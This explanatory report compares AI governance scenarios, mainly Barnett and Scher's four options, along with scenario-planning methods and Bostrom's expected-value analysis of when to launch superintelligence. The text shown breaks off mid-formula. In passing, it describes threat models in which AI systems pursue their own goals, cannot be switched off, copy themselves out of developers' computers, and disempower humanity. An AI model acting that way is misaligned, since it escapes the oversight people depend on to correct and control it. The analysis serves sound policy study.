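# Comparing AI governance scenarios when every option carries a risk of catastrophe

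## What are the options, and what could go wrong under each?

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, institutions and company practices that determine who may build AI systems and on what conditions. Much of it concerns familiar matters such as privacy and liability. A smaller group of researchers studies the possibility that AI will far surpass humans in all strategically important work, which they call superintelligence. Governments would have to choose how to manage that change, and every available option could plausibly lead to disaster.

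In the simplest version of the choice, governments either agree to stop developing more capable AI or let development continue. If they let it continue, a company may build a system that has its own goals and that nobody can switch off. If they stop it, somebody has to monitor the world's advanced computer chips and punish cheats, perhaps for decades, and could use that power to create a tyranny. A country might also cheat successfully and build the dangerous system in secret and in a hurry. Both options therefore carry tail risks, meaning possible outcomes far worse than the typical one, which here are human extinction, permanent tyranny or war between great powers. Policies differ in which of these risks they carry and how likely each one is.

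The choice is also getting closer. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It has published an assessment of how AI research and development was accelerating in October 2026 at Anthropic, a leading AI company.

This report uses "superintelligence" in its older, narrower sense. The US government has started to use "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, under an executive order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

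### Four harms

The most useful overview of the options is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which describes four governance scenarios and compares them on four harms. Each scenario is a course that AI development and the political response to it might take, so it is both a forecast and an option that somebody could choose. Barnett and Scher wrote the scenarios to organise about 400 open research questions. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, and the paper gives the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not of the whole institute.

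Barnett and Scher worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity while pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, with extinction the likely result. The term refers to humanity losing control over its future, not to one company losing control of one program. They regard this as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, because developers cannot inspect the goals a system acquires in training and do not know, even in principle, how to do so. They argue this only briefly and refer readers to earlier work for the full case.

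Misuse means that people cause a catastrophe with AI, deliberately or carelessly, for example by making a biological weapon. War means a conflict between great powers over AI. Lock-in means that a harmful political order or set of values becomes permanent. The standard example is a stable worldwide dictatorship.

The harms share causes, so a scenario with a high risk of one tends to have a high risk of others. When states or companies race, they have less time to notice problems with their systems, and they frighten their rivals. When powerful models spread widely, terrorists gain tools, and a halt would need the agreement of more developers.

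### Four scenarios, and who wants them

Barnett and Scher favour the scenario they call Off Switch and Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments decide to. The Halt is an internationally enforced stop to the development of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day) until it can resume safely. A government could support the Off Switch while doubting that anyone will ever need to use it. Barnett and Scher make the Off Switch their main request because they see too little political will for a Halt.

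A Halt would happen in stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow to buy time, and then a moratorium that could last decades or even centuries. Enforcement would rely on controlling chips, because training an advanced model takes many of them, few firms make them, and large clusters are hard to hide. These controls would become less effective as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Some uses of AI would continue, including narrow systems for biology and medicine. Humanity would lift the moratorium on reaching "justified confidence" that development will not end in catastrophe. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as precedents, but admit that the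 technologies these agreements restricted offered much smaller short-term rewards than AI.

A ban like this now has political backers. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills for one in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The campaigner Andrea Miotti wants governments to act without waiting for another warning shot, as the title of Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, suggests. In the US, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of US policy. Their definition of superintelligence is broader than usual, since it includes systems that only match human performance across a wide range of tasks. Employees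 of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, who also thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would at first bind only the US. Barnett and Scher think a purely domestic stop could be a useful first step, buying time and showing that the US is serious, but that it would not last long as other nations caught up.

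Under the US National Project, the US government takes charge of domestic AI development, tightens security and export controls so that rivals cannot copy the work, and races to superintelligence. The quickest route is to have AI systems do AI research, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. If the resulting system obeys its makers, the US gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country can effectively challenge it. The US then uses this lead to shut down competing projects and set the terms of a new international order.

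Barnett and Scher list seven ways for the plan to fail, in rough order of when they would strike:

1. The US lead turns out to be too small, and China overtakes it.
2. Dangerous capabilities leak to terrorists or rogue states.
3. Rivals respond with sabotage or war.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips, or because automated research pays off less than hoped.
5. The systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals are not the ones their developers intended.
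6. Superintelligence arrives but does not deliver dominance, for instance because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. Those in charge of the project seize power, or fear of such abuse keeps them from using what they built.

Not all of these are catastrophes, since a stalled project might harm nobody, but each one would defeat the plan. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, with text current to April 2026, adds that even if the US won the race, the advanced models would end up with the power.

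For the case in favour, Barnett and Scher point to two essays from 2024, *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They concede that they may have misrepresented other people's scenarios when filling in the gaps. Amodei's public position has since changed. In September 2026 he called on AI firms to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026).

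Light-Touch is the scenario closest to the present. Private companies develop AI, their executives and boards make the main decisions, and the government intervenes little, perhaps helping with security. This approach needs no new institutions, brings economic benefits quickly, and alarms China less than a military crash programme would. It may also spread power more widely than a single national project, though Barnett and Scher call the net effect unclear, since AI could produce great inequality and a power grab would still be possible with many developers. Their main objection is that nobody has explained how this scenario would end well. They can imagine three endings: one actor wins outright and imposes control, defensive technology improves until other people's AI is no longer a threat, or countries agree to monitor each other while they advance together. All three require alignment,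 giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, to be fairly easy.

Supporters of defensive acceleration, a movement associated with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favor the defensive ending and want to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Barnett and Scher expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to stay much easier to make than to defend against. Deterrence would not make up for weak defenses, because threats of retaliation do little to stop a terrorist who is willing to die.

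The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of something like Light-Touch. In late September 2026, the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. The accord remains nonbinding, though *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire 2026) relays a report that on December 3 the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by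 the end of the month.

In the last scenario, Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threats range from cyberattacks and corrupted training data to the destruction of data centres. States have used sabotage before, as when the US and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malicious software.

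Threat of Sabotage holds only if a country can detect a rival's dangerous project and disable it before the rival finishes. So security at AI projects has to be good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough to let foreign governments look in. Sabotage may also stop working as each side learns to block the methods the other has used. Treaties could help by granting inspection rights, or by requiring countries to dismantle data centres so that a secret sprint takes longer. With enough of these additions, Threat of Sabotage starts to resemble the Off Switch. Without them, Barnett and Scher also warn, two countries that no longer fear each other might still rush towards superintelligence for the money.

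These four scenarios are simplified types, and Barnett and Scher expect a mix of them in practice. One can also turn into another. The leaders of a National Project could become alarmed and use their lead to impose a Halt, and a Light-Touch government could nationalise its AI companies once it saw what their models could do.

### The ratings

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario Low, Mid or High on each harm and note the main points on either side.

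| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid | Careful AI development; legitimacy abroad; slower disruption of society | Hard to implement; not a complete strategy; benefits of AI come slowly |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | Central ability to apply safeguards; limited proliferation | Arms race; breach of international norms |
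| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid | Fast economic benefit; less provocation of other countries; easy, as the default | Racing between companies; proliferation; few controls available; untenable |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid | Slower AI development; little cooperation needed | Uncertain stability; escalation |

The ratings are their own judgement, which they say follows mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios, and they attach no probabilities. They define risk as the likelihood and severity of a harm taken together, so a "High" rating does not correspond to any particular probability.

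MIRI rates its favoured option, the Off Switch and Halt, as Mid for lock-in risk, and acknowledges that central control over the world's computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian rule. MIRI thinks the size of that risk depends on how the Halt comes about. If one country imposes a Halt after winning a race, that country is left with unchecked power, whereas an Off Switch that many countries build together seems to carry a fairly low risk.

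Barnett and Scher conclude from this comparison that every scenario except the Halt appears to carry an "unacceptable" risk of catastrophe, and they call the other three reckless. The word "unacceptable" combines an estimate of the danger with a view on how much danger is tolerable. They also list assumptions that would change their plans if wrong, including that alignment is hard, that defensive technology will often fall short, and that a long international Halt is feasible.

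### Putting numbers on the danger

Many people who compare these options want more than ratings of Low, Mid and High, and they usually use expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. As an invented example, suppose continuing development has a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 units and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe worth 0. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Suppose stopping has a 98 percent chance of a duller outcome worth 60 and a 2 percent chance of the same catastrophe. Its expected value is 58.8, so continuing is better. But if the catastrophe is scored at −1,000, because extinction also destroys everything that would have come afterwards, continuing falls to 90 − 100 = −10 and stopping to 58.8 − 20 = 38.8. Stopping is now better, even though the probabilities are the same.

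The probabilities in such a sum are degrees of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects an event given what they know. For example, someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent should think ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if control is lost. A weather forecaster can check forecasts of a 30 percent chance of rain by counting how often it rained on a few hundred such days, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence. Degrees of belief do have to follow rules, such as that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to one and that new evidence should shift them. But two informed people can follow every rule and still disagree widely, with one putting the chance of losing control at 2 percent and the other at 50 percent.

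It also matters whether the world runs a risk once or repeatedly. Launching a particular system is a one-off risk because the system either turns out to be controllable or does not, so a 10 percent chance of disaster is 10 percent in total. Other dangers recur every year. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is a constant *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to 9.6 percent over ten years, passes the one-off 10 percent in the eleventh, and reaches about 40 percent after fifty years and 63 percent after a century. The total stays small over a long period only if the yearly risk falls. A risk that starts at 1 percent and halves each year never adds up to more than about 2 percent.

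The scenarios mix one-time and recurring risk in different proportions. Threat of Sabotage is almost all recurring risk, since every year brings another chance of a misread signal or an attack that escalates. Under Light-Touch, the launches recur because companies release one model after another. The National Project concentrates its danger in one sprint, but some danger remains even if the sprint succeeds. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how the world would then reach a state with no significant "year-on-year" risk of extinction. A Halt postpones the launch but adds a yearly chance that somebody cheats or that the enforcers abuse their power. The world still faces a launch at the end, though supporters of a Halt expect it to be far safer by then.

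## What can scenario planning rank?

Expected-value calculations need probabilities, and nobody has trustworthy ones for superintelligence. Scenario planning is the usual way to plan without them. A planner describes several plausible futures and works out how each strategy would fare in each one. Energy companies such as Shell have long planned this way, and climate scientists do something similar with possible paths of the world economy. The method suits deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop, researchers who study catastrophic AI risk mostly express this uncertainty through narratives and sets of scenarios, and seldom through explicit probability models.

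### Building the scenarios

Corin Katzke explains scenario planning in a review for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios. The planner starts by choosing the uncertain features of the world that matter most to the decision, such as how soon very capable AI arrives or how hard alignment is. The planner then gives each feature a few possible values. Each combination of values is a scenario, often with a story attached. Finally, the planner tests every strategy in every scenario.

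For that last step, Katzke suggests using threat models, which describe how a catastrophe would come about, and theories of victory, which describe how the world would avoid one. Researchers have written much less about theories of victory, but Katzke thinks they may be more useful because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many.

The smallest scenario exercises vary a single feature. The economist Anton Korinek considered three futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that roughly matches people in all areas): business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Anthropic has planned around three levels of difficulty for AI safety. If safety is easy, Anthropic's research makes systems safe and helps to show that they are. If safety is impossible, the same research fails, and Anthropic can use the failure to convince others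 that the problem can't be solved. Planners hope to find options like this research programme, which is useful at both extremes.

Combining Korinek's three futures with Anthropic's three gives nine scenarios. The combinations matter because the value of one feature can depend on another. Taken separately, AGI in 20 years probably looks better than AGI in five, and easy alignment certainly looks better than hard. But if alignment is easy, AGI in five years could be better than AGI in 20.

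Each feature added to a grid multiplies the number of combinations, and Katzke puts the limit for reasoning by hand at four to six features. Hua and Belfield used five to study how well the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. Four of the features have three values each (what drives progress, how fast it goes, what AI can do, and how many developers lead), and the fifth has six (whether the leaders are companies or states, and how they relate to each other). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield considered the features one at a time instead of working through every combination, so they lost most of what a grid can show about how the features interact.

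Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, listed 14 features with 47 values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. That is too many to assess one by one, so they surveyed experts on the likelihood and impact of the values, then used a computational technique called general morphological analysis to work out which values fit together. This left four clusters, which they named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

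Planners adopted scenario planning because they distrusted forecasts, but this method relies on expert forecasts to narrow the possibilities to four scenarios, which are few enough to think about. As Katzke points out, the clusters describe what experts expect, so they are only as good a guide to the future as the experts are.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) uses a causal map instead of a grid. The map links 26 features that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, each with its own set of smaller features. Clarke and colleagues identified the 26 features from the literature and conversations with experts, and their map extends an earlier diagram of the main disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. To represent a policy, a user changes one feature, and the effects pass along the links to the probability of catastrophe. Software can calculate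 the effects once somebody supplies the numbers.

This is the most direct of the three ways to rank policies, since it connects each policy to catastrophe. It is also the most demanding, because someone has to get the links right and put a probability on each. Katzke calls the approach fragile and doubts that a simple diagram can capture a risk that is both complex and unprecedented. He notes that safety engineers have been moving away from cause-and-effect diagrams for similar reasons.

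Whether planners use a grid or a set of clusters, the scenarios alone give them a ranking only if one strategy does best in every scenario. Katzke thinks that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will have to decide which scenarios are more likely. Counting the scenarios in which each strategy does best doesn't avoid this problem, because the count depends on how the planner divided up the possibilities. A strategy that comes first in six of nine scenarios may still be the wrong choice, since the planner could have split those six into sixty. The same caution applies to robust decision making, in which computers generate thousands of futures.

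### Futures and choices

Barnett and Scher use their four scenarios both as forecasts and as options, which blurs the difference between conditions planners can't choose and decisions they can make. Planners can't choose how hard alignment is, so they can only ask how likely each level of difficulty is and what would work at that level. Pursuing a Halt is a decision, and the likelihood of a Halt depends partly on who decides to pursue it.

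The line between what is fixed and what can be chosen also depends on the actor, as Katzke observes. A US National Project is an option for the American president, but the prime minister of Canada has to plan around it.

A full test therefore compares strategies across possible futures. Barnett and Scher's table rates strategies against harms and includes no futures. Its ratings build in their views about the future, above all that alignment is hard, and a reader who disagrees cannot easily remove those views.

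### A ranking that changes with the future

In 2024, researchers from Convergence Analysis published a test of the fuller kind, which Barnett and Scher list among the earlier work most similar to their own. It compares three strategies. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules hold companies to safety standards, nobody tries to dominate, and trustworthy developers stay far enough ahead to build defences before dangerous systems spread. Under Strategic Advantage, the US or a small alliance nationalises or nearly nationalises its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. This strategy is roughly the same as the National Project, and the third, Global Moratorium, is roughly the same as the Halt.

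The researchers varied two features. One is the difficulty of alignment, on a ten-point scale that runs from "today's techniques are enough" to "impossible". The other is the time until AI can fully replace a person who works remotely, at any economically or scientifically useful task. They judged outcomes by a list of priorities, with extinction and futures full of suffering to avoid first, then bad forms of lock-in, and only after that the quality of the future that remains. Simplified to nine cells, their preferences look like this:

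| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: today's techniques are enough | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate: experimental techniques are enough | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard: new approaches needed, or impossible | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

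In the bottom row, nobody can align a powerful system, so it makes no difference who builds it first, and racing is suicidal. In the top left cell, alignment is easy and time is short. The main danger there is what people do with AI, and a single government in firm control could keep it away from terrorists and handle a hostile rival. If alignment is moderately difficult, a central project has another advantage, because it can do as much alignment research on its systems as it likes, while regulators have to write rules for something they can barely measure. If powerful AI is more than 20 years away, the researchers expect ordinary regulation and science to catch up, even on a very hard problem, while the world benefits from safer AI.

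The researchers think the case for a moratorium is stronger if powerful AI arrives extremely soon (their example was 2027), even if alignment is easy, because societies would have had no chance to prepare for misuse.

The researchers describe a moratorium as the safest of the three strategies and the hardest to bring about. They warn that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none, because it would probably slow the most cautious developers most and could cost the leading countries the head start that the other strategies rely on. But the grid leaves out feasibility. They assumed that governments could carry out any of the three strategies and that the reader had no prior preference among them, although they rank Cooperative Development as the most achievable. "Global Moratorium" in a cell therefore means that a moratorium would be best if it could be achieved, which leaves open whether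 governments should try for one.

The study also compares how easily a government could switch strategies later. A government could move from Cooperative Development to either alternative. Strategic Advantage is hard to leave because arms races are hard to stop. A moratorium could give way to cooperation, but if chips had improved in the meantime, lifting it might cause a sudden burst of progress. The researchers therefore suggest cooperation as the default when the future is unclear. This is the closest they come to a ranking that doesn't depend on a forecast. It still depends partly on one, because they rule out cooperation if timelines are very short, when they expect the pressure to race to make it collapse.

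The cells are based on argument rather than measurement, and another team could fill them in differently. The grid is still more informative than a single ranking because it shows where a disagreement comes from. Supporters of a National Project and supporters of a Halt may agree about every cell and disagree only about which cell the world is in.

### What government exercises rank

Governments and policy institutes have also run several scenario exercises. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports the results. The organisers crossed five paths for AI capabilities up to 2030 with two levels of controllability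 and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, giving 30 combinations.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five scenarios. In one, AI stalls at about its current level. In another, advanced but still controllable AI leaves society vulnerable as people hand over more and more decisions. Two have controllable superintelligence, held by rivals in one and by a single power in the other. In the last, nobody controls superintelligence. They preferred extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. They called human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, at least if superintelligence comes soon, but kept the two scenarios that assume such control because some companies and politicians are counting on it.

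Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose a separate response to each of their five scenarios, such as stronger cyber defences for a stall and international cooperation to prevent uncontrollable systems for the worst case. They do not test one strategy across all five, so the exercise does not rank a Halt against a National Project. They do recommend preventing AGI and superintelligence everywhere until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. They justify preparing for the extreme scenarios with a rough expected-value argument that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would be too serious for governments to ignore.

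The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is unusually open about how it chose the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). Its team began with 25 features and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI has sped up AI research at least threefold and whether powerful models are free to download. These have 512 possible sets of answers. The team threw out the sets it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised the types with help from 20 outside experts.

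The team left out, as "irrelevant," worlds in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse. It did this because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought such worlds unlikely. That is a sensible way to prepare a government for trouble, but it means the share of scenarios that end badly doesn't show how likely a bad ending is. The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided not to.

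One of its nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement that restricts the most dangerous AI development. The scenarios treat this as an outcome, though it is a decision for the governments reading them. A team that wanted to rank strategies would have had to treat adopting the agreement as one of the options.

The Canadian government's *Foresight on AI* (Policy Horizons Canada, 2026) also presents four scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions. These exercises can alert officials to a neglected danger or expose a policy that works only if AI progress slows down. They were not designed to choose between governance options, and citing them for that purpose would be a mistake.

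### Why the Halt wins under any weighting

Barnett and Scher's table produces a ranking that at first looks extremely strong. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and by the table's ratings the Halt dominates every other scenario. No other scenario is rated lower than the Halt on any of the four harms. Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage equal it on lock-in, and the National Project and Threat of Sabotage equal it on misuse, but none equals it on loss of control or war.

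The Halt therefore comes out on top whatever weights a reader gives the risks, even if they care ten times as much about dictatorship as about extinction, or the reverse. Another scenario can tie with it only if the reader gives no weight to either loss of control or war. If a reader who is optimistic about alignment changes loss of control to Low for all four scenarios, and changes nothing else, the Halt still dominates because it has the lowest rating for war.

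But this ranking depends on the ratings, which are Barnett and Scher's own judgement. A critic who thinks worldwide control over computing power is the most likely route to permanent tyranny might raise the Halt's lock-in rating from Mid to High. The Halt would then no longer dominate, and the ranking would depend on how the harms are weighted. If Low scores 1, Mid 2 and High 3, and every harm except lock-in has a weight of one, the Halt totals 3 plus three times the weight on lock-in, and Threat of Sabotage totals 6 plus twice that weight. Threat of Sabotage has the lower total, and so ranks better, if lock-in counts for more than three times as much as each of the other harms. That is a strong view, but some people hold it, and the threshold of three depends on the arbitrary scores of 1, 2 and 3.

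Three grades are also too coarse to support the strict form of the claim. If the chance of lock-in were 8 percent under Light-Touch and 20 percent under a Halt, both might reasonably get a Mid. The table would look the same as it does now, even though the Halt would be worse on that harm.

The table also scores only harms. Barnett and Scher list slow benefits among the drawbacks of the Halt and fast economic benefit among the attractions of Light-Touch, but neither affects a rating. With a fifth column for benefits forgone, the Halt would do badly, Light-Touch would do well, and no option would dominate. This omission probably explains why the 2024 study, whose researchers count lost benefits against a moratorium, reaches a different answer when alignment is easy and timelines are long.

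The largest difficulty is that the ratings don't treat implementation consistently. The Halt's Low for loss of control makes sense only if governments have agreed to a Halt, can enforce it and keep it up for as long as it takes. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a Halt is difficult to implement, but they list this as a separate drawback and don't raise any of its risk ratings to account for it. They treat the National Project more harshly. Its High for war presumably includes the dangers of the attempt, since it covers what rivals might do while the US is still trying to win.

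The Halt's rating is a conditional risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe if governments achieve an option, not if they merely attempt it. If governments tried for a Halt, failed, and fell back into Light-Touch, they would face Light-Touch's High risk of misuse. An attempt carries some of that risk, so it is worse on misuse than Threat of Sabotage, which is rated Low, and no longer dominates it. This holds even if failure has no other downsides, and the Convergence Analysis researchers think it could have large ones.

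Barnett and Scher can use the table to argue about which scenario the world should aim for, and much of their research agenda is about how to reach it. That use of the table is reasonable, and the conclusion follows if the ratings are right. But the table doesn't show how much a government should risk to reach that scenario.

### Do scenarios distort judgement?

People who fill in such ratings have probably read detailed stories about how each option would go, and there is evidence that such stories affect the numbers people give. The best-known mistake is the conjunction fallacy, judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. A combination cannot be more probable, because each event happens whenever both do. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a complete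 break in diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break off completely. The second group gave a higher probability.

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen. A scenario with five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, has a 33 percent chance overall, though most readers would estimate it higher. This applies to scenarios of AI takeover and to those in which the US wins the race and uses its lead wisely.

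Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, found the effect in an exercise about the break-up of Canada. According to Econlib (2006), his participants explored increasingly specific paths to disintegration, beginning with Quebec's secession. In Tetlock's words, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The participants raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen. The effect was strongest among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory, when the subject was their own speciality. The more dogmatic "hedgehogs" dismissed the odd hypotheticals and did better.

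This is awkward for AI governance, where open-minded specialists write most of the scenarios. But a single country that stayed together is weak evidence. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by only about one percentage point, so a fairly high probability of Canada breaking up might have been reasonable. Some of the increase in forecasters' probabilities can also be rational. A forecaster who had never thought of an invasion of Poland may have good reason to think a diplomatic break more likely once someone suggests one.

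Defenders of scenario planning also argue that the distortion is useful. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, started from another bias, overconfidence, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow. An executive who is sure that oil prices will hardly move may widen the range after reading a vivid account of a crisis. Schoemaker ran two experiments on such ranges and two on whether people's beliefs were consistent, and concluded that the psychological benefit of scenarios seems to come from using one set of biases to counteract another. That is a decent reason to show scenarios to a complacent minister, but not to trust the probabilities the minister gives afterwards, because nothing guarantees that the two errors cancel out.

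Field evidence on scenario planning is scarce because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, every consultant runs the process differently, companies seldom publish their strategies, and so many outside factors affect how a decision turns out that nobody can credit or blame the method. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-range Investment Decisions* instead reports three field experiments on how the method affects judgement. Contrary to earlier findings, using several scenarios did not make experts more or less confident overall. But they thought better of a particular investment if it proved useful in the scenario they had worked with, and worse of it if it did not.

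If the same holds for AI policy, whoever picks the scenarios has considerable influence over which policy looks wise. Spending a day on the Ottawa workshop's rogue superintelligence scenario will probably make an official more supportive of a Halt, and spending it on a scenario in which China overtakes the US will probably make them more supportive of a National Project, but neither exercise will show them which scenario is more likely.

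Planners often say they ask only whether a future is plausible, not whether it is probable. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment that casts doubt on how much this wording achieves. Participants in a simulated planning exercise chose values for extreme outcomes, with instructions that referred to "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" ones. The values chosen under "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and only "surprising" led people to choose more extreme ones. Calling a scenario merely plausible may therefore do little to stop readers from treating it as a forecast.

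Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) proposes combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasting, so that scenarios supply the questions and forecasters the odds. According to their *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), scenario planners tend to believe that there are too many possible futures to judge anything but plausibility, while forecasters believe that they can estimate the odds. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the American research organisation RAND, and the forecasting platform Metaculus have since turned the combination into a five-step procedure called *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Its users look for features of a situation that are both important to a policy and highly uncertain, because good forecasts of those are the most useful.

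Both features in the Convergence Analysis grid would easily qualify, but only one makes a good forecasting question. Forecasters can predict when AI will be able to do a remote worker's job, and events will eventually show who was right. The decisive evidence about how hard it is to align a superintelligence might arrive only after somebody has built one.

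## What does expected value say about when to build superintelligence?

Waiting to build superintelligence would give researchers more time to learn how to align it, but about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent many of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses expected value to work out how long to wait. It finds that people alive today would often live longer on average if somebody launched superintelligence fairly soon, even if the launch carried a high risk of killing everyone.

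Bostrom reaches this answer from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On an impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might be born later count too, so extinction would also mean the loss of all future generations. Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is the whole of ethics. He leaves the impersonal calculation for later work, which he says he may never do.

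### Now or never

The simplest version of the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom estimates that the average living person has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would invent medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year, and someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 years on average.

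Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, since a failed launch leaves nobody any time at all. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

So the two options break even at a 97 percent chance of extinction. At 90 percent, launching would still give each person an expected 140 more years of life, more than three times what they have now.

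The break-even probability of catastrophe falls quickly if the medical benefits are smaller. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the break-even probability would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. It would be 50 percent at 80 years and 90 percent at 400. Replacing 1,400 years with a billion adds less than three percentage points, so whether the medicine works matters much more than whether it gives people one thousand years or one million.

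The general formula uses two hazards and two quality weights. A hazard is the yearly rate at which people die, and if it stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard. Call the hazard *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

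With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, *m*₀ is 0.025 and *m*₁ is about 0.0007. If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even probability would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. In the 60-year case, it would rise from 33 to 67 percent, so quality changes the break-even probability more when the gain in years is small.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

Nobody actually has to choose between now and never. Alignment research might make a later launch safer, so Bostrom next assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Consider putting off the launch by one more year. Everyone who lives through that year gets a better chance at the long life. Those who die during it lose their chance altogether. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

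*x*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. (If the risk falls by a proportion *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a yearly fall of 10 percent gives an *r* of about 0.105.) People should wait while the risk is above *x*\* and launch when it gets there. With a 10 percent yearly fall, *x*\* is about 19 percent. The best launch date, for a starting risk of *p*₀, is

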